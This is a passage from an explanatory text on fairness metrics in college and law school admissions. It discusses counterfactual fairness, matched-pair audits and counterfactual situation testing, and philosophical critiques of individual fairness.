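An auditor who accepts both the zero-distance condition and the triangle inequality therefore can't say that race should matter only slightly, or only when two applicants have different scores. Fleisher similarly objects that affirmative action cannot count as fair under the training method of Yurochkin and colleagues, because the method requires the same result when only a sensitive attribute changes.

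A college can avoid the conflict by adjusting for something other than race. If it adds 50 points for a low family income or a poorly funded school, two applicants who differ only in race still get the same adjustment. This helps many Black applicants, but not those whose families and schools are well off. People who believe the test itself is biased against Black applicants will also think the adjustment corrects only part of the problem.

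### Two policies and two metrics

An auditor who wants to adjust for race can do so consistently by giving up the zero-distance condition. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 500, and the auditor can use either actual scores or scores with 50 points added for Black applicants. The college is considering two policies. Both set the chance of admission at

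(score − 1,000) / 500

for scores between 1000 and 1500, but one uses actual scores and the other uses adjusted ones.

| Pair | Distance, actual scores | Distance, adjusted scores | Gap if the college uses actual scores | Gap if the college uses adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black 1200 and white 1200 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Black 1200 and white 1250 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| White 1200 and white 1250 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

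Each policy passes under its own metric and fails under the other. A policy that ignores race always passes a matched-pair audit, but here it fails under the adjusted metric because it ignores race. The auditor cannot calculate from these numbers which failure matters, because that depends on whether a score of 1200 means the same thing for both applicants.

US law largely prevents colleges from choosing a metric that adjusts scores for race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, a decision that Alvarez and Ruggieri describe as overturning affirmative action. A US college can't defend itself in court by saying that its metric makes this adjustment. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. An auditor can treat such an essay as a non-sensitive feature,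 since two applicants of the same race may describe very different experiences. The ruling doesn't settle whether the adjusted metric is morally better, and it doesn't bind universities in other countries.

### Estimating what the record would have been

The 50 points in these examples are arbitrary. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a way to estimate such an adjustment. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The imagined change includes everything that group membership influenced, such as test scores. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is fair if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

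P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the sensitive attribute and X is the rest of the record. Both sides describe the same person, with actual record x and actual group a, and differ only in the imagined group.

The main example from Kusner and colleagues uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. A school wants to predict an applicant's average grade in the first year from undergraduate grades and the LSAT, the law school entrance test. The researchers believe that race and sex affect undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades through social factors. They draw this as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph also has arrows to all three results from a student's knowledge, which nobody observes directly and which the researchers assume to be independent of race and sex.

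A second version of the graph leaves out knowledge and gives each result its own error term, for everything about the student that race and sex don't explain. For the LSAT, the equation is

LSAT = b + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + e.

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, fitted equations of this kind to the same data, dividing applicants into white and non-white. They estimated that being non-white lowers undergraduate grades by 0.22 points on a four-point scale and LSAT scores by 4.64 points on an older scale with a maximum of 48.

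Consider a non-white man with grades of 3.70 and an LSAT score of 42. Computing his counterfactual record takes three steps:

1. Abduction estimates his error terms from his actual record. The equations predict grades of 2.99 and an LSAT score of 33.16 for a non-white man, so his error terms are 0.71 and 8.84.
2. Action changes his race to white in the equations and leaves everything else in them alone.
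3. Prediction adds his error terms to the values for a white man, 3.21 and 37.80. The result is a grade average of 3.92 and an LSAT score of 46.64.

With equations this simple, the three steps amount to adding 0.22 and 4.64 points to his record, much as an admissions office adds points to SAT scores. The data determine how many points to add, but only if the causal graph is right. Every non-white applicant gets the same adjustment, regardless of their parents' occupations or which non-white group they belong to. The adjusted record can also be impossible, since an LSAT score of 46 would become 50.64 on a test with a maximum of 48.

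### How this differs from changing race alone

Álvarez and Ruggieri tested an invented admissions rule that doesn't use race. It adds 0.6 times the grade average to 0.4 times the LSAT score and admits anyone whose total is above 20.8. They based the cut-off on typical entry requirements at Yale's law school.

| Record | Grades | LSAT | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.70 | 42 | 19.02 | reject |
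| Race changed, all else fixed | 3.70 | 42 | 19.02 | reject |
| Counterfactual record | 3.92 | 46.64 | 21.01 | admit |

The rule passes a matched-pair audit, as any blind rule must, but it is counterfactually unfair to this applicant. The size of the effect also depends on how the rule combines grades and LSAT scores. It gives grades the larger weight, but grades run only to 4 while the LSAT runs to 48, so a full grade point counts for just 1.5 LSAT points. A law school that first put both on a common scale would get different results from the same causal model.

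Counterfactual fairness can even require a model to use race. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges drivers of red cars more because aggressive drivers tend to choose red. Members of one racial group also tend to choose red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car overcharges them. To estimate aggression correctly, the insurer has to know how much of a driver's preference for red comes from group membership. Two drivers with the same car and different races may then pay different prices, which violates the zero-distance condition.

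We can state counterfactual fairness as a similarity metric. In the version with error terms, the auditor puts two applicants at distance zero if they have the same error terms. Kusner and colleagues point out that individual fairness can also be counterfactually fair when it treats people with the same background factors equally. But the auditor can't also put applicants who differ only in race at distance zero without repeating the collapse, because the non-white applicant with an LSAT score of 42 would be at distance zero from both a white applicant with 42 and one with 46.64. The two conditions agree only if race has no effect on the rest of the record.

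### How accurate the fair models were

Kusner and colleagues compared four models that predict first-year grades. The table gives each model's root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of its mistakes.

| Model | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, undergraduate grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and undergraduate grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Error terms for LSAT and undergraduate grades | 0.918 |
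| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add has an error about 3% larger than the unaware model's, and Fair K's is about 6% larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues call this a small sacrifice. That is hard to judge because they don't report the error of a model that predicts the same grade for everyone. If that error were about 0.95, even the full model would predict little, and the fair models would have lost much of what it could predict. The errors also measure how well the models predict first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from reproducing that bias.

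To test fairness, they assumed the graph with knowledge was correct, generated records with the original and altered attributes, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted for every change except a change of sex. The unaware model showed a similar pattern but was closer to fair. Changing sex made little difference because sex had almost no effect on LSAT scores or undergraduate grades in the fitted graph.

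This test can't show that the graph is right. Fair K is fair under the graph by design, since it uses only a quantity that the graph makes independent of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally can't be disproved, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They recommend treating the equations as provisional. The choice of counterfactual is also disputable. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes an alternative to imagining an intervention on race, and reports from the same law school data that the two approaches can lead to different choices of model.

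An auditor who accepts the graph still has to decide which of its arrows represent unfairness. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a lower share of women than men in the 1970s. Women tended to apply for courses that rejected more people. If women chose their courses freely, Kusner and colleagues see nothing unfair in the resulting gap, and they offer a version of their definition that holds the choice of course fixed. If schools had steered girls away from the subjects with more places, an auditor might want the counterfactual to change the course as well, though the data would look the same in both cases.

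### Comparing an applicant with neighbours of the counterfactual record

A counterfactual record describes nobody who actually applied, and a court may want evidence about real people. The situation testing described in the previous section compares a rejected applicant with the nearest real applicants inside and outside the protected group. Alvarez and Ruggieri change the second half of that comparison. Their method, counterfactual situation testing, works as follows:

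1. Find the k applicants from the protected group whose records are closest to the complainant's actual record.
2. Compute the complainant's counterfactual record, and find the k applicants outside the group who are closest to that.
3. Subtract the second set's rejection rate from the first set's. If the difference is above a chosen threshold, flag the case as possible discrimination.

Álvarez and Ruggieri illustrate the idea with a university that decides tenure by counting publications. Clara and Mike each have 12 papers and are both denied tenure, so comparing them suggests no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research shows that parenthood reduces working time more for women in academia than for men. If she would otherwise have had about 18 papers, a better comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri want auditors to recognise that choosing Mike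 is also a decision about who is similar, though they don't claim he is the wrong choice.

The choice made a large difference for race in the law school data. With 50 neighbours in each set and a threshold of zero, ordinary situation testing flagged 61 of about 3,500 non-white applicants, while the causal version flagged 337. The counts for gender were close, at 229 for the ordinary version and 253 for the causal one. With 25 neighbours, the causal version flagged slightly fewer women, 106 against 117.

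Since the admissions rule ignores race, two applicants with the same grades and LSAT score always get the same decision. The 61 cases must therefore come from imperfect matches, in which the white neighbours had slightly better records than the non-white ones. Most of the additional cases probably come from the adjustment. It adds about 2 points to an applicant's total, so it can turn a rejection into an admission for anyone who missed the cut-off by less than that.

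An experiment on invented loan data shows more clearly what the method measures. Alvarez and Ruggieri built in a penalty that lowered women's salaries and bank balances, and had a bank decide on those two features alone. With 15 neighbours, the ordinary method flagged 55 of 1,712 women and the causal one flagged 288, including all 55. In the cases that only the causal method found, the bank had rejected on average 92% of the women and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men near the counterfactual records. These women fared no worse than men with similar finances, but worse than men with the finances the women would have had without the penalty.

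Whether that is discrimination by the bank depends on whether the bank should correct for a disadvantage it didn't cause. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the method for indirect discrimination under European Union law, which can make an organisation liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. Even under that law, a flagged case is only initial evidence, and the bank or university can try to justify its practice. The number of flagged cases depends on how large an effect the causal model assigns to race or gender, so the larger number doesn't show that the method is more accurate.

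The method adds to counterfactual fairness, which compares one actual record with one imagined record. A model could reject both and count as fair, even though it accepted most people close to the imagined record. Looking at several neighbours reveals such borderline cases and lets the auditor calculate a confidence interval. But the intervals can be misleading. In one loan case, the bank had rejected everyone in the first set and nobody in the second, and the formula gave an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, even though about 15 neighbours are too few to remove all uncertainty. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples, which would be a better choice here.

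### Whether race can change while everything else stays fixed

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea behind matched pairs. As Álvarez and Ruggieri present her argument, race is not a separate trait that we can switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. It has shaped where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret what they do. If we imagine a white applicant with exactly the record of a Black applicant, we ignore much of this influence by supposing that the Black applicant would have reached the same point in life as a white person.

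This objection is serious against treating matched pairs as similar people, but weaker against using them to examine a model. An auditor who changes the race entry in a file and gets a different decision has learned that the model responds to that entry, without having to imagine how the applicant's life would have differed had they been of another race. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that change the name on a job application, which they interpret as changing one part of race, the employer's perception of it. The auditor needs to assume that the matched pair are similar people only to conclude that the different decision was unfair.

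Álvarez and Ruggieri see their adjusted comparator as an answer to Kohler-Hausmann, since it lets the rest of the record change along with race. But she would probably not accept it. They report that she largely opposes using causal models to test for discrimination and is suspicious of attempts to measure an effect of race. If race consists partly of the schools and neighbourhoods that the model treats as effects of race, then no causal arrow between them describes the relationship correctly.

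Kusner and colleagues reply that denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. That is a reasonable defence of the general approach, but it makes the estimates harder to interpret. It is unclear which changes the figure of 4.64 LSAT points includes. Better schools might account for most of it, or the test's own questions might, and a university would have different reasons to correct for each. Álvarez and Ruggieri also complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative, but she may still be right that the current comparison is mistaken.

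### The metric depends on a prior judgement

Fleisher's objection applies to both actual and adjusted scores. He compares two colleges that both use race to predict which applicants will succeed. The first trains its model on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the model learns to favour them even when applicants' other features are the same. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the college and among employers holds Black students back. The second college adds points to Black applicants' scores to correct for bias in the test and to promote diversity.

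Both colleges can satisfy the definition of individual fairness by using a metric that puts some distance between Black and white applicants with the same record. Fleisher thinks the first college is clearly worse, and argues that nothing in the idea of similarity explains why. He therefore calls the definition circular, because we have to judge which uses of race are fair before we can build the metric.

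The zero-distance condition would rule out both colleges' models. An auditor who wants to condemn one and permit the other has to write a metric that adjusts scores in only one direction, and the reason for choosing that direction comes from outside the definition.

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) presents this as a dilemma. If race can affect similarity, a model is allowed to treat two people differently when they differ only in race, which is what individual fairness seemed designed to prevent. If race can't affect similarity, the auditor still has to decide what to do about features that correlate with race, and how much correlation is too much. Using machine learning to choose the relevant features doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that the model that chooses them is fair.

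Eva prefers to compare groups. His criterion allows two groups' average scores to differ by no more than their actual rates of the predicted outcome differ. If 80% of white students and 70% of Black students graduate, a college's average predictions for the two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The auditor doesn't have to compare individuals, but Fleisher's problem remains. If racism at the college causes part of the graduation gap, the criterion still lets the model predict the whole gap. Eva answers that fair predictions need not lead to equal decisions, and that a college could still favour disadvantaged applicants when it admits students. The college would have to decide at that stage whether race may change which applicants count as similar.

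### Metrics that favour a group

Räz argues that without restrictions on how people choose the metric and the features, individual fairness may require almost nothing, and that someone can use this freedom to disadvantage a particular group. An admissions office could do so without mentioning race. Suppose a college measures distance as

d(x, y) = |S(x) − S(y)| / 500 + 0.30 × L(x, y),

where S is the test score and L is 1 if exactly one of the two applicants has a parent who attended the college, and 0 otherwise. The college can then give the child of a graduate a 70% chance of admission and another applicant with the same score a 40% chance. If most of its graduates are white, this policy mainly helps white applicants. It still satisfies individual fairness under the college's metric, and the metric satisfies the zero-distance condition for race.

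Detailed applications make such manipulation easier. No two applicants write the same personal essay, so a college that reads essays is close to the case Räz describes, in which the features identify every individual and any policy can pass. The college could justify almost any pair of decisions by pointing to a difference between the essays, unless the metric limits how much essays count.

Räz also considers the defence that individual fairness is meant to make people state their choices about fairness openly. He sees some merit in this but doubts that those choices have to be expressed as distances. A distance can't express every rule a college might want, such as a rule never to rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one. He recommends combining individual fairness with group measures, which would reveal a large racial gap in admissions even if the college's metric permitted it. Fleisher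 also accepts that individual fairness may be useful for bringing together fairness judgements that people have already made.

The reply is more convincing for a metric that the college publishes. An admissions committee can favour the children of graduates for decades without saying by how much. If it has to publish the 0.30 in the formula, rejected applicants can ask why a parent's degree counts as much as 150 points on the test. Writing down distances can also expose a contradiction. A college might promise to treat applicants with equal scores alike regardless of race, and also to add points for the disadvantages that come with race. Each promise sounds reasonable, but if both are written as distances, the college has to treat a score of 1200 like a score of 1600.

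A metric based on a causal model is harder for outsiders to challenge. A law school could publish an adjustment of 4.64 LSAT points, but the number means little without the graph and equations used to calculate it. Applicants would need to know that the school had assumed the same effect for every non-white person before they could object to that assumption.
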